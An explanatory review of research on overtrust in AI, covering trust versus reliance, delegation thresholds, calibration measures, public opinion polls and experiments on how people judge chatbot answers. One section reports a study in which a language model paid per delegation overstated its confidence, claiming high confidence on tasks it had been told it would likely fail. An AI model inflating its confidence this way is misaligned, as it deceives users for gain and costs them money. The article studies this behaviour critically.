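# How inflated beliefs about AI competence lead to exploitable overtrust

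## What overtrust means and how it is measured

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that an AI system is more accurate or reliable on a task than it really is. Someone who thinks a chatbot answers 95 out of 100 tax questions correctly, when it really answers 80, overtrusts it on tax questions. The same person may judge it fairly, or too harshly, on cooking or law. The study of overtrust grew out of research on autopilots and factory controls. Overtrust matters more now that people ask AI systems for advice about health, money and work, and use AI agents, which take actions for them such as sending email, buying goods or running commands. It can help fraudsters sell investments on the promise of what AI can do, and it can lead users to give agents tasks and permissions with less checking than the agents' error rates call for.

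Whether people in general overtrust AI is an open question. Many polls find that people distrust it. Some experiments find algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does as well or better, while others find the opposite preference, called algorithm appreciation. Answering the question requires terms that distinguish inflated beliefs about AI from justified ones, and both from simply using a system.

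### Trust and reliance

For measurement purposes, trust is a belief about how well a system will do a task, and reliance is doing what the system's output suggests, whatever one says about trusting it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) placed both on a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. It treated trust as an attitude based on beliefs, rather than as a belief itself. Defining trust as a belief lets researchers compare what people believe about a system's accuracy with its actual accuracy.

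Trust in a system and reliance on it can each occur without the other. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An employee whose firm has replaced the help desk with a chatbot relies on the chatbot whatever she thinks of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists other motives for relying on a system that have little to do with believing in it, including saving time, reducing workload and finding out what it can do.

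People's beliefs about an AI still affect how they use it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were substantially more likely to delegate decisions to it. The link was strongest for grammar questions and weakest for questions about images, where people were already delegating a great deal. But trust ratings are a poor substitute for records of what people did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

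The act of relying on an AI is also hard to measure, because a person who agrees with the AI can have reached the same answer independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. This definition works when the AI offers one answer to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a conversation with a chatbot often doesn't present such a choice, since a user may keep one claim from a paragraph, drop another, and absorb the framing of the whole.

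### Misuse and disuse of automation

Most of this vocabulary is older than chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They traced it largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the event is. If one flight in 1,000 has a certain fault and the detector wrongly sounds on 1 per cent of healthy flights, pilots hear about ten false alarms for every real one. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator.

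Lee and See opened with cases of misuse and disuse. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit of automation.

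Lee and See drew on such cases to define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They added that trust should have resolution, meaning that it rises and falls with real differences in capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions at particular times rather than to the whole system. Specificity is hard to achieve with a chatbot that answers every kind of question in the same fluent prose, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an illusion of universal competence.

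A trusting temperament is different from overtrust, and asking people how trusting they are does not identify those who overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 per cent of its failures in one condition, against 18.7 per cent for the comparison group. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

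### When delegation pays

Delegation is the transfer to a system of the authority to carry out a task. With AI agents, as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes, users also give up much of their say over how the agent does it. Whether to delegate depends on four quantities: the probability *p* that the AI succeeds, the gain *G* if it does, the loss *L* if it fails, and the value *V* of doing the task oneself. Delegation is worthwhile when

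*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L* > *V*,

or, rearranged, when *p* exceeds (*L* + *V*) / (*G* + *L*). The idea has roots in the automation literature, where *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traced both failings partly to people misjudging what the automated and manual options were worth.

Suppose an agent books travel. A correct booking saves the user $10 worth of time, a wrong one costs her $90, and making the booking herself leaves her no better or worse off. The threshold for delegating is 90/100, or 0.9. If she believes the agent succeeds with probability 0.95, she expects to gain 9.50 − 4.50 = $5 per booking, so she delegates. If the true probability is 0.80, she loses an average of 18 − 8 = $10 per booking.

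Her mistake costs her money only because the threshold lies between her belief and the true figure. If the true figure had been 0.92, she would still have overtrusted the agent, but delegating would have earned her $2 a booking. A second user who believes the figure is 0.85 when it is 0.60 makes a larger error but loses nothing, because he doesn't delegate. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the possible loss were only $10, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the first user's error would be harmless. As the possible loss grows, the threshold rises towards 1, and a slight overestimate is then enough to put a user's belief above it.

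This is also why overtrust differs from overreliance, which means following AI advice, or approving AI actions, that turn out to be wrong. A user who correctly believes in a success rate of 0.95 is right to delegate the bookings, but she will still rely on a wrong one about one time in twenty. One bad outcome is therefore weak evidence that she held a false belief about the AI's accuracy or made a poor decision given her belief. Guo and colleagues object to scoring people case by case because it mixes up these two errors.

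Checking the AI's work can reduce the losses from overtrust but doesn't always eliminate them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can inspect the AI's output and redo the task if she finds an error. It shows that delegating without inspection can lower the overall chance of success when the AI is less reliable than the worker. In the travel example, suppose that checking costs nothing and the user makes the booking herself whenever she catches an error. If the AI's true success rate is 0.80 and she catches half the errors, she still loses an average of $1 per booking. She must catch about 56 per cent of them to break even.

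The rule uses a single value of *p*, but an AI system's accuracy varies from task to task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes an ideal rule, under which users delegate exactly those tasks on which the AI's error is within their tolerance. However, users seldom know the error for each task. The paper also describes organisations that delegate only when they have strong evidence of safety. This means they delegate fewer tasks, and what they learn depends on what they have already delegated.

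### Calibration and discrimination

When accuracy varies, a person's beliefs about it can fail separately in calibration and in discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between how likely people think answers are to be right and how often those answers are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An analyst sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

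calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUC as the share of bets one would win by repeatedly drawing one right and one wrong answer at random and betting that the right one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a win. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect.

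Both measures apply to people as well as to machines. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed each participant a chatbot's answers to 40 questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Comparing these estimates with the chatbot's accuracy measures overtrust directly, provided the analyst also checks the direction of the error, because the calibration error does not show whether people were too confident or not confident enough.

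Two readers judge ten AI answers, six of which are right. Ana gives every answer a 60 per cent chance of being right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this case to show that perfect calibration can carry no information about individual answers. Ben gives the right answers a 95 per cent chance and the wrong ones 85 per cent.

| Reader | Confidence in the 6 right answers | Confidence in the 4 wrong answers | Calibration error | AUC |
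|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1.0 |

Ben's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. He overtrusts the AI badly, yet at the travel example's threshold of 0.9, he accepts the six right answers, rejects the four wrong ones and earns $60. Ana accepts none and earns nothing. If the loss from an error falls to $40, the threshold drops to 0.8. Ben then accepts all ten answers and loses $100, while Ana still accepts none. Her beliefs keep her from losing money but don't help her pick out a good answer. Ben's beliefs rank the right answers above the wrong ones, but he needs to know where to set the cutoff.

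Poor discrimination, or following AI advice on the wrong occasions, may cost people more money than following it too often or too seldom overall. Guo and colleagues separated these two losses in an earlier experiment with questions from the American law-school admission test, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People followed the AI too often, but that cost them little. Nearly all the loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. If that holds more widely, helping users spot an AI's errors will do more for them than telling them its average accuracy.

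Averages can also hide the errors that matter most. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out that the calibration error gives the same weight to a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy at every level of confidence. At 55 per cent confidence, that gap means 50 errors in 100 answers instead of the expected 45. At 95 per cent, where people make high-stakes delegations, it means 10 errors instead of 5, twice as many as expected. In a set of 1,000 answers, one wrong answer given with 99.99 per cent confidence adds only about 0.001 to the calibration error.

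### What makes overtrust exploitable

Overtrust becomes exploitable when another party gains from the gap between believed and true accuracy and can widen it. If the travel agent's owner charges $2 a booking, a user who knows that the success rate is 0.80 never pays. A user who believes it is 0.95 still expects a profit after the fee, so she pays every time, and the owner collects the fee whether or not the bookings are right.

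*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this situation formally. A user can do a task herself or delegate it to an AI agent at a lower cost. The agent knows its own chance of success, reports high or low confidence, and earns a fee whenever the user delegates, whether or not it succeeds. Only concern for its reputation keeps it from overstating its confidence, and the user sees how well it performs only on tasks she delegates. In the two-period version of the game, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user took every report as honest, she would attribute failures to bad luck. Bluffing then wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation, so the agent would start doing it.

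They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true probability of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate its own accuracy, the model was overconfident even without the incentive. The incentive widened the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy from about 10 percentage points to 19. It also worsened discrimination, halving the difference in average confidence between the model's right and wrong answers. Among answers to which the model gave 90 per cent confidence or more, accuracy was 86.8 per cent without the incentive and 74 per cent with it. At the stakes of the travel example, before any fee, a user who acted on those reports would lose about $3 a task without the incentive and $16 with it.

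Suspicion helps such a user only a little. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, because the agent in the game bluffed, a user who took its reports at face value lost 68 per cent of what an honest agent would have brought her. A user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. The users in this study were mathematical rules, so it shows how a fee can affect an AI's stated confidence but not how real people respond. The model does predict that agents inflate their stated confidence more when they care less about future business, and a fraudster who plans to disappear with the first payment hardly cares about it.

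### AI-themed and AI-assisted scams

An AI-themed scam is a fraud that lures victims with a false promise about what AI can do, such as that a trading bot cannot lose. The seller tries to push the victim's estimate of *p* above the threshold, and the offer need not involve any AI. An AI-assisted scam is a fraud made with AI tools, such as a phone call in a cloned voice that begs a parent for bail money. The victim is wrong about who is speaking and may never think about AI. If anything, a parent who doubts that software can copy a voice is easier to fool, so a higher estimate of what AI can do would protect her, whereas the trading-bot victim needed a lower one.

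Some frauds are both, for example a faked video of a celebrity recommending the trading bot. All of these are often grouped as "AI scams" in headlines and loss figures, so the totals cannot show how much money people lost through overtrust. To work that out, an investigator has to know what each victim believed about AI when they paid.

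## What the public believes AI can do

Opinion polls are the broadest evidence on what people believe about AI, although most recent ones cover only the United States. They show that the public is generally wary of AI and rates it below human professionals at most skilled work. Many people also hold false beliefs about how chatbots produce answers and about who pays when the answers are wrong. The polls seldom show whether people overestimate AI's accuracy, because pollsters rarely ask about anything that can be tested.

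### Wariness and competence

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026. About half (49 per cent) said they used AI chatbots. Forty per cent expected AI's impact on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16 per cent expected it to be positive, and 31 per cent expected equal amounts of both. Respondents were less pessimistic about their own lives, where 31 per cent expected a negative effect and 23 per cent a positive one. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 48 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022.

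Other pollsters found much the same mood. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of respondents think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, while 9 per cent think it does more good than harm. In October 2026, 64 per cent of respondents told the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

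But people can fear AI because they think it is good at things. Gallup also found that 79 per cent expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. This suggests they think AI can do the work, though some may expect employers to replace staff with something worse. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 30 were the most likely both to use chatbots (66 per cent) and to expect AI to harm society (48 per cent). Expected harm is therefore a poor measure of expected accuracy, and people who dislike AI may still overtrust it on a particular task.

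Questions about trust are more relevant, but the answers depend heavily on what people are asked to trust AI to do. In a poll of 13 to 16 February 2026 for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) found that 35 per cent of Americans trusted AI at least a fair amount and 58 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Six weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens how much they trusted AI to do four specific things. To provide accurate information, 47 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount and 45 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Only 23 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions. The February figure alone would therefore understate how many people trust AI on facts.

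### AI compared with professionals

The strongest polling evidence that people may underestimate AI comes from the same spring survey, which ran from 31 March to 2 April. YouGov asked how capable AI was at 22 tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally", and then how the comparison would look in ten years. Each respondent rated a random 15 of the tasks. The table shows the percentages for nine of them, with "much" and "somewhat" better or worse combined.

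| Task | AI better now | About equal now | AI worse now | Not sure now | AI better in ten years | AI worse in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47 | 20 | 19 | 14 | 45 | 20 |
| Creating software | 34 | 20 | 24 | 23 | 37 | 23 |
| Predicting weather patterns | 33 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 40 | 20 |
| Predicting stock-market trends | 26 | 23 | 27 | 25 | 32 | 24 |
| Conducting scientific research | 26 | 17 | 39 | 19 | 28 | 33 |
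| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22 | 21 | 38 | 18 | 31 | 34 |
| Driving cars | 14 | 16 | 54 | 16 | 22 | 41 |
| Performing surgery | 14 | 13 | 48 | 24 | 21 | 44 |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10 | 12 | 58 | 19 | 13 | 56 |

AI came out ahead on only four of the 22 tasks: translation, software, weather and personalised recommendations. Opinion was evenly split on stock-market trends. On the other 17, more people rated AI worse than the professionals than rated it better, usually by a wide margin. In Gallup's surveys, Americans also still rate AI below people on every task included in both 2023 and 2026, though the gap has narrowed slightly. Over those three years, the share who think AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds moved to "about as well" rather than "better".

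In the ten-year forecasts, the share answering "better" was at most nine points higher than in the current ratings on any task, and on translation it was two points lower. Yet Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. By their own account, then, many people had underestimated its progress, and if they are doing so again, these forecasts are too low.

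It is harder to say whether the current ratings are too low, because each must be judged against a different standard. The 54 per cent who think AI drives worse than a professional may have been thinking of a driverless taxi on streets its maker has mapped or a driver-assistance system in a private car, and the right answer could differ between the two. Even an accurate high rating can mislead. Nearly half the respondents rated AI as at least as good as professionals at predicting stock-market trends. They may be right, since most professional fund managers fail to beat the market over long periods, but they would be wrong to conclude that AI can pick winning shares for them.

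### Whether AI is "smarter than you"

A survey by Elon University in North Carolina is often taken as evidence that people are in awe of AI. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, surveyed 500 American users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from 21 to 23 January 2025. He asked whether the models they used were smarter or less smart than they were. The answers were:

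- a lot smarter: 26 per cent
- a little smarter: 23 per cent
- about as smart: 18 per cent
- a little less smart: 9 per cent
- a lot less smart: 10 per cent
- don't know: 14 per cent

Forty-nine per cent of the users surveyed called the models smarter than themselves, with a margin of error of about five points. This doesn't show that they overestimated the models. If a model scored just above the median user on a fair test of intelligence, about half of users would be right to call it smarter. The survey can't show whether the users who gave that answer were the ones who would be right, although users with college degrees were more likely than others to call the models a lot less smart. The answer's accuracy also depends on the date. Someone who overrated the models of January 2025 could have given the same answer about the far more capable models of late 2026 and been correct.

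A later YouGov poll, *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), covered the general public, including people who rarely or never use AI. In July, YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI could think better or worse than the average person, and 33 per cent chose better, 29 per cent worse and 25 per cent about the same. When asked to compare AI with themselves, more respondents said it thought better than said it thought worse. About half the public rated AI above Donald Trump and about half rated it above Joe Biden, but Democrats and Republicans disagreed along party lines, so these answers reflected opinions of the two men more than opinions of AI.

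The poll's more useful results compare AI with people on separate kinds of thinking. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44 per cent rated AI better than people and 18 per cent rated it worse. On complex reasoning, 33 per cent rated it better and 28 per cent worse, and on creativity, 25 per cent rated it better and 37 per cent worse. People evidently believe AI is more competent at some kinds of thinking than at others, so their trust has some of the specificity that Lee and See asked for, at least between broad kinds of task.

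In all three areas, people who used AI a lot rated it higher than those who rarely or never did. A single poll cannot show why. Regular use may have taught people what AI can do, those who already thought well of it may have been more likely to take it up, or fluent answers may have inflated users' opinions over time.

### How people think chatbots produce answers

False beliefs are easier to identify when pollsters ask about facts. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI works. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the full public dataset. Most respondents (86 per cent) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39 per cent said that AI systems learned to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33 per cent thought programmers had written down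 rules for writing.

Asked how a chatbot responds to a prompt, 45 per cent of respondents said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28 per cent chose the correct option, that the system uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Regular users did no better, with 27 per cent correct and 44 per cent choosing the database.

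Mishra argues, plausibly, that the database picture probably leads people to trust chatbots too much. A database that lacks a record normally returns nothing, so someone with this picture would expect the same of a chatbot that doesn't know the answer, and would be unprepared for a fluent, made-up one. That would hurt discrimination in particular, because the made-up answer would look like the result of a successful search. But he doesn't compare how much people trust chatbots with how they think chatbots work, so the link remains a hypothesis. The picture is also partly right for chatbots that search the web before they reply. And some respondents may have avoided the correct option because "guessing" sounded too dismissive.

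Mishra also reports that when respondents were asked what "hallucination" means as applied to AI, 51 per cent correctly answered that AI systems make things up, while 21 per cent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. Mishra concludes that the other half did not understand that AI systems make things up, but the question tested vocabulary, and a person can fail it and still know from experience that chatbots get things wrong. Non-users did slightly better than users, by 52 per cent to 49, but that gap is too small to mean much given the survey's 3.2-point margin of error.

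### Awareness of errors

Many people who rely on chatbots know that these tools make mistakes. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 24 to 30 August 2026, in which 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots said they came across inaccurate information there at least sometimes. Most adults (65 per cent) never get news from chatbots, and only 15 per cent do so at least sometimes, up from 9 per cent in 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that most people who don't use chatbots at all gave concern about accuracy as a reason, though lack of interest was the most common major reason.

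Users were more positive in Rainie's earlier survey, where 70 per cent were satisfied with the accuracy of the models they used and 21 per cent were not. Rainie also asked roughly half the sample whether they had ever made a significant mistake or bad decision by relying on wrong information from a model. Of these, 23 per cent said yes, and more than half of that group said it had not happened very often.

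These figures are ambiguous because people can report only the errors they notice. A user who never checks answers will find few mistakes and be satisfied with the accuracy, and may be the person who overtrusts the system. A careful reader of the same answers would report more mistakes. The 57 per cent in Haner's figures could mean that chatbots often get the news wrong, that their readers are alert, or both.

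### Beliefs about protection when AI is wrong

In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published an online survey conducted on 24 July 2026. The 666 respondents were aged 18 to 40 and either owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Of these, 56 per cent trusted AI tools, compared with 47 per cent for television and radio, 46 per cent for the press and 29 per cent for social media influencers. Two-thirds expected to rely on AI more over the next year.

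Of the respondents, 73 per cent knew that AI can give inaccurate information and 86 per cent knew they needed to check its sources. Yet 44 per cent believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32 per cent thought they could get compensation from an official scheme or ombudsman if AI advice went wrong. The FCA counts both beliefs as mistakes because its rules do not cover general-purpose chatbots. The first belief is less clearly mistaken than the second, since a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall under those rules, and some respondents may have had such a tool in mind. Thirty-eight per cent thought it was fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone, though this is an opinion about how to behave rather than a factual error.

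Because 73 and 38 per cent add up to 111, at least 11 per cent of the sample both knew that AI can be inaccurate and thought it fine to rely on AI alone. By the same arithmetic, at least 17 per cent knew about the inaccuracy and believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated. A warning that AI can be wrong would only repeat what these people already know.

False beliefs about compensation can lead to the same bad decisions as overtrust, even when a person judges the AI's accuracy correctly. For example, an investor might gain £100 by following an AI tip if it is right and lose £100 if it is wrong, compared with doing nothing. By the delegation rule, she should follow the tip only if it has a better than even chance of being right. If she wrongly expects to recover £80 of any loss, she treats the possible loss as £20, and her threshold falls to 20/120, or about 17 per cent.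 She will then follow a tip that she correctly believes has only a 30 per cent chance of being right, and lose £40 on average. A poll about AI's accuracy would not detect her error, because she is wrong only about the size of the loss.

The FCA's sample was young and interested in investing, so it does not represent the British public. A quarter of the American users in Rainie's survey said a language model had helped them with a major investment or financial decision, although only 7 per cent said it played a major role.

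### Why polls seldom show inflated beliefs

Most polls report neither how accurate people think an AI is on a particular task nor its measured accuracy on that task. Whether people say they trust AI depends on how accurate they think it is and how accurate they need it to be. If a chatbot answers 80 per cent of tax questions correctly, everyone in one town might trust it while underestimating it, because they think it gets 70 per cent right and consider that good enough. In another town, everyone might think it gets 90 per cent right but distrust it because they want near-perfection on taxes. Researchers who ask for numerical estimates, as Steyvers and colleagues did, avoid this problem, but they do so in experiments rather than national polls.

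It is also unclear which system people are rating. When the Pew Research Center asked what technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, 29 per cent named chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, and 7 per cent images and videos.

The polls don't compare how well AI systems perform on a defined task. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes one such comparison, in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Someone who distrusts chatbots and uses a search engine instead would have been worse off on these questions. The public's habits also don't match the results, since most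 Americans never get news from chatbots, but 60 per cent read AI search summaries, according to Gottfried and colleagues. The test covered only foreign propaganda, so its results may not carry over to questions about health or money.

Polls are even weaker evidence of reliance, because people misjudge how much they will use AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared how often participants said they would use AI for various tasks with how often they actually did. Almost nobody said they would use it to find another word for "enjoy", yet 54 per cent did. Stated and actual use differed significantly on eight of the 12 easy versions of the tasks, but on only three of the 12 hard ones.

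Some users say they rely on AI more than they would like. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 39 per cent of users felt they were becoming too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. It also reports that 65 per cent of American adults had used a model in the past week, far above the 49 per cent Pew found three months earlier for any use of chatbots. It compares the 65 per cent with 52 per cent in early 2025, but that earlier survey counted everyone who had ever used a model. Estimates of how many people rely on AI therefore depend a good deal on the pollster and the question.

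The polls give more reason to think that Americans, on average, underrate AI at skilled work than that they overrate it. The evidence is only suggestive, because it consists of low ratings without matching tests and forecasts that allow for little progress. Even if the public underrates AI on average, the people who overrate it can still be exploited. In YouGov's spring survey, 6 per cent thought AI was already much better than professionals at predicting stock-market trends. A few careless answers can inflate a share this small, but 6 per cent of adult American citizens would be around 14 million people, and someone selling a trading bot needs to persuade only a tiny fraction of them.

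## How people judge an AI's competence from a few answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule has to judge the reply without knowing how often the chatbot gets tax rules right. She starts with an expectation, which may come from advertising, the news or earlier use. She reads the answer and decides whether it looks right. She then uses that judgment to estimate how reliable the chatbot is in general, including on her next question, which may be about another subject. She can overestimate or underestimate the chatbot at each of these steps, and researchers have run experiments on each.

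### Expectations before the first answer

What people hear about a model before they use it affects their opinion of it afterwards. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 Americans one of six models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a web page introducing their model. For a third of them, the page described the model they would actually use. Another third read about a better model, and the rest read about a worse one. Everyone then worked with their model on an image, a message to a recruiter and some humorous acronyms.

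Before using the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale and the undersold group rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed after participants used the model, but it did not close. The quality of their work depended on the actual model rather than the description, but it did not predict how much their opinions changed. Opinions improved when the model met participants' expectations and when they became more confident working with it. At least two of the tasks had no single right answer, so participants had little evidence to correct a first impression. The effect of a false description might fade faster on questions whose answers people can check.

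Temperament also affects how accurate people expect an AI to be before they have seen it do anything. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation initially expected the AI to be right about eight percentage points more often. Those with higher AI literacy also expected more of it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, but attributed this to a feeling that AI is magical, not to a belief that it is more capable, so both results can be true. The first study also had people rate their own literacy, so some of the high scorers may have been enthusiastic about AI rather than knowledgeable about it.

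### How well people judge single answers

Steyvers and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether people can tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. Across two experiments, 301 participants estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now long out of date. The researchers compared people's estimates with each model's internal confidence, the probability the model assigned to its answer. Participants saw the answer and the model's explanation of it, but not this probability.

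| Model and type of question | Accuracy on the questions used | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Random guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so the participants did only slightly better than chance, while the models' internal numbers contained a good deal of information that was missing from the explanations. The participants were also much worse calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mostly because they overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

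The choice of questions probably exaggerates the apparent overtrust. Steyvers and colleagues sampled questions across the models' confidence levels, so participants saw many more low-confidence answers than an ordinary user would. Even a participant who knew how often GPT-3.5 was right in general would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The sampling is a weaker explanation for participants' difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones. That difficulty is also consistent with their own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They gave the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right on 33 per cent of questions, while the model had been right on 39 per cent of the same ones.

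In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long ones were typically 64 to 115 words. The shortest were about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at picking out the right ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar result from a small study in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, which could easily be chance.

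Participants did pay attention to expressions of doubt. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people's estimates of the model's accuracy were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more clearly. But their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

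No one seems to have directly repeated this study on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer work has instead tested the confidence models state, which is all most users can see. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still overconfident on average. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones, although two models beat the human tester.

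*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of the six leading models tested, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Some models were consistently much more confident than others, so a user who compares two chatbots by how sure they sound may learn more about how they express themselves than about whether their answers are right. This was a case study of one unusual task, judging a writer's age, and stated confidence may be more useful on ordinary factual questions.

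### From one answer to the next question

Even a user who can check an answer still has to decide what it implies about other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, called this inference the human generalization function and wrote it as

*b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*),

which is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model *f* will answer question *x* correctly, after the person has seen its answer to a different question *x*′. If *b*(*x* | *f*) is what the person believed beforehand, the effect of seeing the answer is

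Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) − *b*(*x* | *f*).

To measure how seeing one answer changes people's judgement of a model, researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered another question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, moral philosophy and logic puzzles. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates, so they trained a program to find pairs that would lead people to do so.

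People seem to be fairly selective about what they infer from an AI's answers. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, was unlikely to affect what they thought of a model's arithmetic. They also seem to learn more from mistakes. A statistical model of the responses estimated that people had, on average, a 46 per cent chance of changing their minds after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one. The model, built on a small language model called BERT, predicted which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs with an AUC of 0.81, so people generalise in consistent ways, even when they are mistaken.

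Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that some of this consistency arises because people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. A person who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add two fractions, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. Dreyfuss and Raux call applying this reasoning to AI "human projection". It can lead users to trust an AI too much or too little, depending on which answers they happen to see.

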